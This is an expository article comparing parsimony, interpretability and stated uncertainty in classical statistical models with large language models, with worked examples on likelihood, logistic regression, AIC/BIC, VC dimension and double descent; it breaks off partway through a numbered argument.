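# Parsimony, interpretability and explicit uncertainty in statistical models and large AI models

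## How statistical models and large AI models are built and used

A statistical model is an equation that relates an outcome to other quantities and allows for random variation. It has a modest number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an analyst fits to data to estimate, explain or predict something. A large AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is also a function from inputs to outputs but has billions of parameters. In both cases, a computer fits the model by searching for the parameter values that make it agree best with the data.

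Statisticians have long preferred models with few parameters (parsimony), parts a person can understand (interpretability) and a stated margin of error on each estimate (explicit uncertainty). Large AI models appear to lack all three, but how far they do depends on how each kind of model is built and used.

### Fitting, and the standard error

Suppose that 6 of 20 patients respond to a drug, and the model has a single parameter θ, the chance that a patient responds. The likelihood of a particular θ is the probability of the observed data if that value were true. Here it is proportional to θ⁶(1 − θ)¹⁴, which is highest at θ = 0.3, so 0.3 is the maximum likelihood estimate. *Score and information* (Breheny, 2025) plots the logarithm of this curve. Near its top, the log curve is almost a parabola, so two numbers describe its shape there, the location of the peak and how sharply it curves. A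 sharp peak means that values slightly away from 0.3 fit the data much worse, while a flat one means that a wide range of values fits about equally well, which leaves θ uncertain.

Statisticians call the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak (minus the second derivative) the observed information. The Fisher information is the average of this curvature over all the data sets that could have been observed. The standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the information. For 6 responses in 20, the information is 20/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 95, and the standard error is about 0.10. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.10 to 0.50. Information adds across independent observations, so 60 responses in 200 would give ten times as much information and a standard error of about 0.03.

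A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, but it does so only to the extent that the parabola is a good approximation. When Breheny simulated data with a true θ of 0.8, likelihood-based 95% intervals contained it 88.3% of the time with 10 observations, 93.2% with 100 and 94.9% with 1,000.

Adding parameters to a model can only improve its fit to the data at hand, but the extra parameters partly fit noise that will be different in new data, a problem called overfitting. The expected squared error on a new case is the sum of noise that no model can remove, the square of the bias, and the variance. Bias is the systematic error of a model too rigid to follow the real pattern. Variance is how much the fitted model would shift if the analyst drew a new sample. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) compared polynomial curves of degree one to eight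 relating the fall in cholesterol to the share of doses taken by 164 men on a cholesterol-lowering drug. The cubic came out best. A straight line would miss the bend in the data (bias), and an eighth-degree curve could follow individual men's results (variance).

Analysts guard against overfitting by testing the model on data kept out of the fit, or by using criteria such as AIC and BIC that penalize a model for each parameter. They also limit the number of parameters before fitting. *From logistic regression to AI* gives a common rule of thumb of at least ten events per parameter. By this rule, a trial with 200 patients, 40 of whom have the outcome of interest, supports a model with at most four parameters.

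### One line of a logistic regression

Logistic regression is the standard statistical model for outcomes that either happen or do not. Say a hospital wants to know how smoking bears on wound infection after an operation. If p is a patient's probability of infection, p/(1 − p) is the odds, and the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where x₁ is 1 for a smoker and 0 for anyone else, and the other x's are age, length of operation and so on. The computer finds the b's by maximum likelihood and prints a row for each. The row for smoking might read: coefficient 0.7, standard error 0.2.

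The coefficient is a difference in log-odds, so raising e to that power gives an odds ratio, here e^0.7, or about 2.0. Smokers have about twice the odds of infection of non-smokers who are alike on the other variables. The 95% interval for the coefficient is 0.7 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or 0.31 to 1.09, which converts to odds ratios of 1.4 to 3.0. For a patient whose risk would be 20% as a non-smoker (odds of one to four), the estimated risk as a smoker is about 33%, with an interval of 25% to 43%. The coefficient lies 3.5 standard errors from zero. If smoking made no difference, a coefficient at least that far from zero would occur in about one in two thousand samples.

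The two numbers therefore give the direction and size of the association, an indication of how far to trust that size, and grounds for ruling out zero. They do not establish that smoking causes infections, since smokers may differ from non-smokers in ways that nobody recorded. The standard error also does not account for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

Efron gives a real example of such a table. Staff at an African facility took 11 measurements on each of 812 very sick babies, of whom 207 died. Efron rescaled each predictor so that one unit is one standard deviation. The coefficient for "resp" is 0.784 with a standard error of 0.140, which gives an odds ratio for death of 2.2, with an interval of 1.7 to 2.9. The coefficient for "hr" is 0.013 with a standard error of 0.108, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a modest one in either direction. In a second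 year, with only 246 babies, the coefficient for "resp" was 1.13. Standard errors are needed to judge whether the two years agree. The second estimate falls just outside the first year's interval, but its standard error is larger because the sample is smaller, perhaps 0.25, so the difference is unremarkable.

### How a large language model works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

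The network computes the probabilities in layers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a small open model with 1.48 billion parameters, 16 layers and a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. A lookup table turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by tables of weights (the usual word for a network's parameters), mixes in numbers from earlier tokens, and passes new lists of the same length to the next layer. After the last layer, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This final step is a logistic regression with 100,278 possible outcomes instead of two, and its predictors are 2,048 numbers that no analyst chose or named.

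Pre-training sets the weights. The computer repeatedly takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, finds the probability that the network gives to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. This is maximum likelihood, the principle that gave 0.3 for the drug, applied on a much larger scale. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 per parameter. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists some 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. *From logistic regression to AI* suggests 100 tokens per parameter as a very rough norm and remarks that this is not so far from the rule of ten events. But real models vary widely around that norm, and neighbouring words in a text are far from independent, unlike patients in a trial.

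After pre-training, a network continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Developers therefore add post-training. In instruction tuning, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, they train the network on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. They then use feedback on the network's own answers. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a model of those preferences. Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, points out that this is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer the first answer to the second. Further training makes the network more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Feedback can also be automatic, as when a program checks the answer to a mathematical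 problem.

Post-training uses much less data than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens of post-training data for the open Olmo 3 family, against 5.93 trillion for pre-training. Post-training still changes what the model's probabilities mean. After pre-training alone, a probability of 0.44 for "all" is an estimate of how often that word would come next in text like the training text. After post-training, that probability also reflects which answers people or checking programs rewarded.

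### The same question put to a language model

Someone at the hospital could describe a patient who smokes to a language model and ask whether the wound will become infected, yes or no. The model gives each of those two tokens a probability, and the user can compare them, much as Jurafsky and Martin compare "positive" with "negative" to classify the sentiment of a sentence. Suppose "yes" gets 33% of the two tokens' combined probability, and 20% when the user changes the patient to a non-smoker. The odds ratio is again about 2.0.

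This 2.0 supports weaker conclusions than the one in the regression table. It is not stored in any single weight, because the effect of the word "smokes" results from billions of multiplications. It applies to one description of one patient, and a different wording may give a different ratio, whereas the regression has one coefficient for everybody. It also has no standard error, and asking the question a hundred times does not supply one. The spread of the answers shows how the network divides probability among tokens, while a standard error measures how much the fitted numbers would change if the data had been different. Measuring that directly would require training the network again on other text.

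A user who asks a language model for an odds ratio with a 95% interval will probably get a well-formed one. It may come from a published study in the training text, or it may only look as if it does. A language model with access to the hospital's records and to statistical software can do better by running the regression, but the interval then comes from the regression rather than from the language model itself.

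In exchange, the hospital can use the language model for a wider range of tasks. The model can process a doctor's notes as written, without a data set of past patients or a list of variables, and it can also respond to questions on unrelated subjects.

### Two cultures and three tasks

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. The data modelling culture assumes that the data came from a random process of a specified form and estimates that process's parameters. The algorithmic culture treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture and thought that it had served them badly.

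He granted that a logistic regression gives a simple picture with confidence intervals, but objected that the picture is of the model, and matches nature only if the model does. The usual checks are poor at catching a mismatch. In a regression he simulated with seven variables, standard tests accepted a linear model until the true relationship was extremely non-linear. Many different models can also fit the same data almost equally well. An analyst who wants the best five predictors out of 30 has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and typically many of them fit within 1% of the best but differ in which variables appear important. A standard error computed as though the chosen model were the only candidate doesn't account for either problem.

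Efron, who had commented sceptically on Breiman's paper, returned to the dispute in 2020 and divided regression into three tasks: prediction of new cases, estimation of the underlying relationship, and attribution, which means finding the predictors that matter. The table for the sick babies can be used for all three, but they are not equally hard, and a poor estimate can still predict well. For 25 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1, the median has 57% more squared error than the mean as an estimate of the true centre, but only 2% more as a prediction of the next observation, because most of the prediction error comes from the new observation itself.

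Efron's most telling example used measurements of 6,033 genes from 102 men, about half of them prostate cancer patients. He trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that classifies by majority vote) on half of the men, and it misclassified one of the 51 others. It had used 348 genes. He deleted all 348 and trained a new forest, which made no errors. The forest doesn't need any particular genes because so many carry a little information, so a list of the genes it used is no guide to the disease. Accuracy also fell when Efron trained on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested on the rest, instead of splitting them at random. The errors rose from one to 12, possibly because the study's methods had gradually changed.

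Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron*, replied that they saw more of a continuum between the old methods and the new. Large language models partly support this view, since they are fitted by maximum likelihood and end in a logistic regression. But they are built for prediction, and anything they contribute to estimation or attribution is a by-product. That leaves three questions. Is a large model as complex as its billions of parameters suggest, or does it use only part of that freedom? Can a person read it, as a doctor can read a row of the table for the babies? And does its stated confidence match how often it is right, and can someone put a valid margin of error on its answers?

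## Parsimony: what is counted, and why statisticians value it

Parsimony, also called Occam's razor after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is a preference for the simpler of two models that account for the same data. Scientists use the word "parsimony" for two different preferences, which *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) calls parsimony by constraints and parsimony by components.

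A model is parsimonious by constraints if it can fit only a few of the patterns that data might show. For example, a model in which an untested drug does nothing is compatible with only one result, apart from noise, while a model in which the drug may have an effect of any size in either direction is compatible with almost every result. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as variables, causes or mechanisms. Dubova and colleagues give the example of Noam Chomsky's universal grammar, an attempt to derive all human languages from a small set of rules. A less parsimonious account would have separate rules for different languages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* makes a similar distinction between theories with fewer entities or causes and theories with fewer adjustable parameters.

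In regression, a model with more parts can usually fit more patterns, because each new variable adds an adjustable coefficient. A theory whose parts are fixed can have many of them and still fit few patterns. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and electrically charged particles, has many theoretical components, but its predictions are so precise that very few possible experimental results would agree with it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument* (Sterkenburg, 2023) discusses a standard example of the opposite kind, the curve sin(αx). Its single parameter, α, sets how fast the wave oscillates. With a suitable choice of α for each case, the curve can separate arbitrarily large sets of points into positive and negative ones in every possible way.

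Even counting parameters requires decisions. The family of all cubic curves has four adjustable coefficients, while a cubic already fitted to data has none. An analyst can also use a penalty to hold coefficients close to zero, so that a model with 50 coefficients is only as flexible as an unpenalized model with ten. Statisticians call this lower figure the effective number of parameters, and it depends on the data as well as the equation. For a large language model, the number of weights is at best a rough measure of flexibility. It does not measure the number of components, because a single weight does not usually stand for a variable or a cause.

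### AIC and BIC

The two best-known criteria for choosing between statistical models both count parameters. If k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood at its peak, then

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

and the model with the lower value wins. Suppose that a hospital has records of 200 patients with a yes-or-no outcome. Model A is a logistic regression with an intercept and two variables, and model B adds five more variables.

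| | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | −120 | 246 | 255.9 |
| Model B | 8 | −113 | 242 | 268.4 |

B has the lower AIC and A has the lower BIC. B's five additional variables lower −2 ln L by 14 points. That is more than the 10 points AIC adds for them, at 2 per parameter, but less than the 26.5 points BIC adds, at ln 200, or about 5.3, per parameter.

The penalties differ because the criteria estimate different things. Hirotugu Akaike, who introduced AIC in 1973, wanted to know how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source. The maximized likelihood overstates this because of overfitting. If the model is roughly right and the sample is large, fitting k parameters raises ln L by about k/2 above its value at the true parameters. On new data, the fitted parameters give an ln L about k/2 below that of the true ones. The maximized ln L is therefore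 too high by about k, and since AIC is on the scale of −2 ln L, the correction is 2k.

BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, approximates the probability of the data under the model as a whole, so it helps judge which model is more probable. The gap of 12.5 in the table corresponds to odds of about 500 to one in favor of A, if the two models were equally probable beforehand and little was known about the coefficients.

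AIC and BIC tend to make different errors. If the five variables were useless, AIC would still select B in about 7.5% of samples, however large n was, while BIC would do so in fewer than one sample in 10,000. But if the variables have small real effects, BIC will leave them out until the sample is large. Five useless variables would improve the fit by about 5 points on average by fitting noise. If the other 9 of the 14 points reflect real effects, they will grow in proportion to the sample size, while the BIC penalty grows only with its logarithm, so BIC would also favour B at about 600 patients. A hospital that only wants to predict outcomes therefore has reason to use B now, but a researcher who wants to claim that the five variables belong in the equation should wait for more data.

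### Spreading probability thinly

The reasoning behind BIC is easier to follow in a smaller case, such as the earlier trial in which 6 of 20 patients responded to a drug. We will assume that the existing treatment works for 30% of patients. In a narrow model, the new drug is no different, so θ, the chance of a response, is 0.3. In a flexible model, θ may be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally probable before the trial.

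Under the flexible model, all 21 possible results, from no responses to 20, have the same probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. Under the narrow model, exactly six responses has a probability of 19%. The result therefore favours the narrow model by four to one, although the flexible model can fit it just as well by setting θ to 0.3. The probability is lower under the flexible model because a Bayesian analyst averages the likelihood over every possible value of θ, and most of these values fit badly. If 12 patients had responded, the probability under the narrow model would have been 0.4%, and the data would have favoured the flexible model by 12 to one.

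*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) traces the history of this automatic Occam's razor and splits the average likelihood into two factors: the likelihood at the best fit and an "Occam factor", which measures how much averaging lowers it. In the drug trial, the flexible model's Occam factor is about one quarter. In larger models, each well-determined parameter contributes a factor of roughly one over the square root of n, which is where the ln n in BIC comes from.

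Description length leads to the same penalty. A sender could transmit the 200 outcomes to someone who already has the patients' other data. Without a model, this takes 200 bits, one per patient. With model A, the outcomes take −log₂ L bits, or 173, but the sender must also transmit the coefficients. Each coefficient needs only as much precision as the data can support, which takes about ½ log₂ n bits, here 3.8. The total, which is BIC in different units, is 185 bits for A and 194 for B, so A gives the shorter message. For a neural network, ½ log₂ n per weight can be far too much, because the data barely constrain many of the weights. Some researchers replace half the parameter count with a measure called the local learning coefficient.

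Sterkenburg points out that the description length of a single hypothesis depends on the language used to describe it. Any hypothesis that is short in one language can be made long by designing another. More refined versions of the method avoid this problem by measuring the complexity of a whole family of hypotheses.

### Are simpler models likelier to be true?

The Bayesian calculation supports an argument that simpler models are more likely to be true. A model that could fit many patterns has to divide its probability among them, so it assigns less to each. If a narrow model and a flexible one fit the observed data about equally well, the narrow one assigned those data a higher probability. By Bayes' theorem, the data then raise the odds of the narrow model. It is now more likely to be true than the flexible model, unless the flexible model was more probable to begin with.

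Fowlie uses an example from the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, in which the height of a falling object is measured at several times, to compare two laws. In the quadratic law, height depends on time and time squared, and the cubic law adds a term in time cubed. After four measurements, the evidence favours the quadratic law by about 120 to one. The largest contribution, a factor of about 18, comes from the third measurement. The first two measurements roughly determine the quadratic law's two parameters, so it predicts a narrow range for the third, while the cubic law still allows a wide one.

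The figure of 120 depends on an assumption about the cubic term. Fowlie let its coefficient vary around zero with a standard deviation of 50 metres per second cubed, which might suit a fluttering sheet of paper. If the term represents a possible drift in the strength of gravity, the coefficient must be far below 1. The cubic and quadratic laws then make nearly the same predictions, and the data hardly favour either. So the penalty falls on models that spread their predictions widely, and an extra parameter does not in itself make a model less probable.

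The argument also depends on the odds before the data came in, which in some fields are against the simple model. Fowlie cites the statistician Andrew Gelman, who in 2009 doubted that social scientists should favour models that omit variables for the sake of simplicity, and the biologist Francis Crick, who thought Occam's razor useful in physics but dangerous in biology. Dubova and colleagues note that psychologists regard populations, times and places as important influences on behaviour, although many of their models leave these out. Where most variables probably have some effect, a model in which five of them have exactly none is improbable from the start, and evidence favouring it by 500 to one may not be enough to overcome that.

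This objection seems right for the social sciences, but it is compatible with much of parsimony by constraints. An analyst who shares Gelman's doubt can give up parsimony by components, keeping all seven variables in model B, and still choose priors that pull the coefficients towards zero.

### Cost, checking and decisions

Simplicity also has practical advantages. A model with fewer parts needs fewer measurements, less memory and less computation. A model with narrow predictions is easier to refute, since more results would contradict it. These are good reasons to use the simpler of two equally accurate models, whether or not it is true.

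Dubova and colleagues mention a rule that predicts next week's flu-related doctor visits from the most recent count alone, which takes almost no computation. They also give cases in which a compact model takes more computation than a larger one. The chemical master equation describes how the numbers of molecules in a reaction change randomly, and solving it for a particular reaction can require long simulations. One research group trained a neural network to predict the solutions, which is faster once training is done.

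Being easy to test is also less of an advantage if the model is badly wrong. In a computer simulation by Dubova and others, the scientists' models could not represent the process that produced the data. Scientists who chose experiments to test, confirm or refute their current models ended up with worse models than those who chose at random.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that simplicity can be well defined when comparing the computing resources that algorithms need, but doubt that Occam's razor has much bearing on decisions. Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that when several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, a scientist should choose among them by criteria such as simplicity, although he admitted that the choice would be partly arbitrary. Dominitz and Manski object that he never explained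 why the scientist must choose just one. The scientist could instead report what would happen under each plausible hypothesis.

Response rates in recent American election polls are commonly below 2%. The simplest assumption is that nonrespondents would vote as respondents do, and a bigger poll with the same response rate cannot test it. Dominitz and Manski prefer to assume only a limit on how far the two groups may differ, which gives a range of possible results. A range is less convenient than a single number, but a decision maker needs to know when the best choice differs between the two ends of the range. Likewise, if model A puts a patient's risk below the threshold for treatment and model B puts it above, choosing A for its simplicity hides a disagreement that the doctor should know about.

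### Do simpler models predict better?

In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to argue that they do. On the traditional view, data cannot settle what form a curve should take, so the choice falls to prior probabilities, background theory or a taste for simplicity. Forster and Sober replied that the data do bear on the question, because they allow an estimate of how accurately each family of curves will predict. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

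1. The aim is to predict new data from the same source.
2. A model's fit to the data at hand overstates its accuracy on new data, and the overstatement grows with the number of adjustable parameters.
3. A good estimate of predictive accuracy therefore subtracts something for each parameter.
4. So if two models fit equally well, the one with fewer parameters can be expected to predict better.

None of this requires nature to be simple. John Norton's chapter *Simplicity in Model Selection* describes it as a revelation to philosophers of science, who had regarded simplicity as an obscure metaphysical notion and now found it in a mechanical rule. But according to Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization* (2026), most philosophers now think that AIC cannot explain, for example, why astronomers were right to prefer Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's.

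The conclusion applies to models that fit equally well, but in practice constraining a model usually worsens its fit. Dubova and colleagues conclude that constraints improve prediction when they rest on reliable assumptions and harm it otherwise. Counting parameters cannot establish whether those assumptions are at least roughly right. For predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, or how children in disadvantaged families will fare, they find little evidence that complex models do better than models with a few important variables. But a model in which aspirin has no side effects would predict badly, because aspirin is known to affect the body in several ways. In brain research, overly simple models have produced false evidence of oscillations when the activity was only changing slowly across space and time.

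### Sterkenburg's defence from learning theory

Sterkenburg's papers aim to justify a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. The first uses statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when an algorithm that does well on examples will also do well on new cases. The algorithm chooses a rule from a fixed set, called the hypothesis class, and the measure of simplicity applies to the whole class.

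That measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. One example is the class of rules of the form "high risk if the patient's age is between a and b". These rules can label two patients of different ages in all four possible ways, but with three patients, no rule can label the youngest and oldest high risk and the middle one low risk. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 2. The sine curves have an infinite VC dimension despite having only one parameter, so the VC dimension measures parsimony by constraints.

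The central theorem of the field concerns the gap between a rule's error rate on the training examples and its error rate on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

c √((VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for every rule in the class at once, where c is a constant. If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no such guarantee. A class with four times the VC dimension needs roughly four times as many examples for the same guarantee. Sterkenburg's argument then has two premises. To be assured that training error is a good indication of true error, and that the algorithm will find nearly the best rule in the class, an analyst must keep the class simple. And an analyst should want these assurances. It follows that an analyst should keep the class simple, as far as knowledge of the subject allows.

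Sterkenburg adds that last condition because the theorem limits only the gap. A class with one rule in it has a VC dimension of zero, so the rule's training error estimates its true error well, but that error may be very high. The theorem also assumes that all cases are independent draws from one unchanging source. It gives no reason to prefer a simple rule to a complicated one, since a small class of complicated rules has just as good a guarantee as a small class of simple ones.

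Analysts often know too little to commit to one small class. The second paper, still a preliminary version, therefore deals with structural risk minimization. The analyst orders many classes by VC dimension, and the algorithm selects the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of its class. Norton's work suggests the objection that such an ordering helps only if it happens to match the facts, in which case simplicity is just a name for what the analyst already believes about the subject.

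Sterkenburg answers that the procedure is a good bet even for someone without such beliefs. His example has 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule lies in the 25th class, the error margin in the guarantee is a little over half what it would be for an unpenalized search of the largest class. If the best rule lies only in the 100th class, the margin is about 2% larger than for that search. If the algorithm settles on a class near the end, or finds only rules with high training error, the analyst has a warning that the ordering was poor and can start again.

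This is a sound but modest defence of trading some fit for simplicity. The analyst still has to choose the ordering, and in the unlucky case the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Dominitz and Manski do not dispute the argument on the question of truth. They quote Sterkenburg's statement that the first argument does not assume the best hypothesis is simple, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

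Large neural networks are a harder problem for the defence. They come from extremely flexible model classes, and developers sometimes train them with no explicit penalty for complexity, yet they still predict well. In some experiments, the error on new cases falls again as the number of parameters grows past the point where the model fits every training example, a pattern known as double descent. Sterkenburg leaves open whether some revised form of Occam's razor can account for it.

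## Why models with more parameters than data can predict well

A model interpolates its training data if it reproduces every training example exactly, including the noise. Some interpolating models predict new cases well, and some of them improve as they grow. The trade-off between bias and variance suggests that they should predict badly, because the error on new cases should fall and then rise in a U-shaped curve as an analyst adds parameters.

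### Double descent and benign overfitting

Mikhail Belkin and three co-authors drew attention to this in 2019, in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias-Variance Trade-off*. They increased the number of parameters in several kinds of model while keeping the training data fixed. The error on new cases followed the U-shaped curve up to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and then fell again. They named this pattern double descent, although Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to a 1989 paper by Opper and others.

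Benign overfitting means that a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) contrasts it with tempered and catastrophic overfitting. In tempered overfitting, the predictions are roughly right but clearly worse because the model fitted the noise. In catastrophic overfitting, which occurs at the peak of the double descent curve, the predictions are wrong almost everywhere.

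In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained image-recognition networks that fitted random labels perfectly. The same kind of network predicted well after training on the true labels. A class of models that can fit random labels has a very large VC dimension, so the guarantee that Sterkenburg relies on gives almost no information about how well those models will predict. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) called the combination of overfitting and good prediction one of the key mysteries of deep learning, and showed that it also occurs in linear regression, where it is much easier to understand.

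### Many perfect fits, and the smallest one

A regression with two coefficients and a single data point can fit that point perfectly in infinitely many ways. If the input is x = (1, 2) and the outcome is y = 5, a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits perfectly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The coefficient pairs (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all satisfy this equation, but for a new input of (1, 1) they give predictions of 5, 4, 3 and 2.

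The usual solver returns the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients, measured by the sum of their squares. The four sums are 25, 10, 5 and 10, and no other perfect fit has a sum below 5, so the answer is (1, 2). Statisticians call this the smallest-norm or minimum-norm solution. The general formula is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where each row of X is one training input. Here XXᵀ is 1² + 2² = 5, so w is (1, 2) × 5/5, or (1, 2).

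Gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks, reaches the same solution if the coefficients start at zero, even though nothing in the method explicitly keeps them small. Each step adds a multiple of the training input to the coefficients, so they remain a multiple of (1, 2), and only one such multiple fits the data. For a new input of (2, −1), which is at right angles to the training input, the model predicts zero. The data contain no information about that direction, so the coefficients never moved along it.

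*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) proves a general version of this. With n training examples and more than n features, the smallest-norm fit makes the same predictions as an ordinary regression with only n coefficients, one for each of n summary features that the method constructs without using the outcomes. In the example above, the model has two parameters, but the data determine only one number.

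A second example shows how a perfect fit to noise can do little harm. Suppose that two similar patients have outcomes of 4 and 6, so a sensible prediction for a third is 5. The model has one shared feature, equal to 1 for everybody, and a private feature for each of the two patients, equal to 0.1 for that patient and 0 for everyone else. The smallest-norm fit gives the shared feature a coefficient of 4.98 and the private features coefficients of −9.8 and 10.2. It reproduces the 4 and the 6 exactly, and it predicts 4.98 for a new patient because the noise has gone into the coefficients of the private features, which are 0 for that patient.

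If the private features were 1 instead of 0.1, the model would predict 3.3 for the new patient, and the overfitting would no longer be benign. Bartlett and colleagues found similar conditions for benign overfitting. Roughly, the real pattern must lie in a few directions along which the inputs vary a lot, and there must be a great many other directions, along which the inputs vary only a little, to absorb the noise.

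This also helps explain the peak. A model with exactly as many parameters as examples normally has only one perfect fit, which has to match the noise even if that takes enormous coefficients. Each further parameter adds more perfect fits, so the overall size of the coefficients in the smallest fit can shrink but not grow.

Lavie and colleagues demonstrate the benefit with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves of increasing degree. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, a degree-ten term needs a coefficient about 4.6 times as large as a constant term's to have the same average size. The smallest-norm fit therefore uses low-degree terms where it can and high-degree terms mainly to fit the remaining noise. Across three target curves, the error depended heavily on the number of terms when there were fewer terms than data points. Once terms outnumbered data points, any sufficiently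 large number of them worked well.

### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth and colleagues argue that double descent in such models does not contradict the U-shaped curve. They repeated three of Belkin's experiments that involve no neural networks, mainly with 10,000 training images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In each experiment, they found that the parameter count combined two quantities. The second descent began where the experiment stopped increasing one and started increasing the other.

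The first experiment used decision trees. A tree sorts images into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions, and predicts the average label of the training images in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues counted leaves as parameters. But a tree cannot have more leaves than there are training images, and it usually stops growing earlier, when every leaf contains only one kind of digit. To add parameters beyond that point, they averaged the predictions of more and more fully grown trees, which is a different kind of model. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, adding leaves gave an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and adding trees lowered the error until it levelled off. They could move the peak in the error, or remove it, by switching from adding leaves to adding trees at a different point.

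Boosting gave the same result. It builds small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The experiment added ten-leaf trees until the training error was almost zero, and then averaged several separately boosted models. The test error fell a second time only because of the switch to averaging.

In random-feature regression, the computer transforms each image into a chosen number of random wave-like features and fits a linear regression to them. No switch is visible here, because the experiment only adds features. But past 10,000 features, many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the solver returns the one with the smallest coefficients. The data then determine 10,000 coefficients however many features are added, and the extra features just improve the summary features. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects by setting the number of summary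 features themselves. The error fell and then rose as they increased that number, but it only fell as they added raw features beyond it. By alternating between adding summary features and adding raw features, they produced error curves with several peaks, some of them in models that never fitted the training data perfectly.

They then put all three methods on a common scale. Each method predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, so statisticians would call it a smoother. If the weights for an input are s₁ to sₙ and the label noise has variance σ², the prediction has variance σ²(s₁² + … + sₙ²). The effective number of parameters is n times the average of this sum of squares over a set of inputs. For an ordinary regression with fewer parameters than data, measured on the training inputs, it equals the number of coefficients. For a method that averages the k most similar training examples,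 it is n/k, so with 10,000 examples it is 10,000 if k is 1 and 100 if k is 100.

Statisticians had always measured this number on the training inputs. Curth and colleagues also measured it on new ones. On a training input, an interpolating regression returns that input's own label, so the effective number stays at 10,000 however many features there are. On new inputs, the effective number falls as the model grows. In the regression with one data point, the label has a weight of 1 in the prediction for the training input and 0.6 in the prediction for the new input (1, 1). When Curth and colleagues plotted the error against the effective number on new inputs, for the task of telling zeros from other digits, the error followed U-shaped curves with no separate second descent.

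This is convincing for the three methods, but the effective number of parameters can be calculated only after training, so it cannot be used to guarantee in advance that a large model will turn out to be simple. The 2023 paper also covers only non-neural methods. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the measure to small neural networks by treating training as many nearly linear steps. They trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs. As the networks grew past the interpolation threshold, the effective number kept rising on the training images but fell on new ones. The method needs a calculation for every example at every training step, which would probably take too much computation for very large networks.

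Double descent may have little to do with large language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that it tends to disappear when developers suitably restrain the model, for example by stopping training early, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. Many language models, including Llama 3.1 405B, also have fewer parameters than training tokens. But the second descent occurs because the fitted function can become simpler as the number of parameters rises, and this also applies to language models.

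### Wilson's argument for a soft preference

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. His central idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that rules none of them out. A hard restriction, such as allowing only straight lines, excludes every other solution from the start. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Real data may have a complicated structure, so a model should be able to represent any pattern that could describe them.
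2. A flexible model overfits when training has no preference among solutions that fit equally well, since many of these predict badly.
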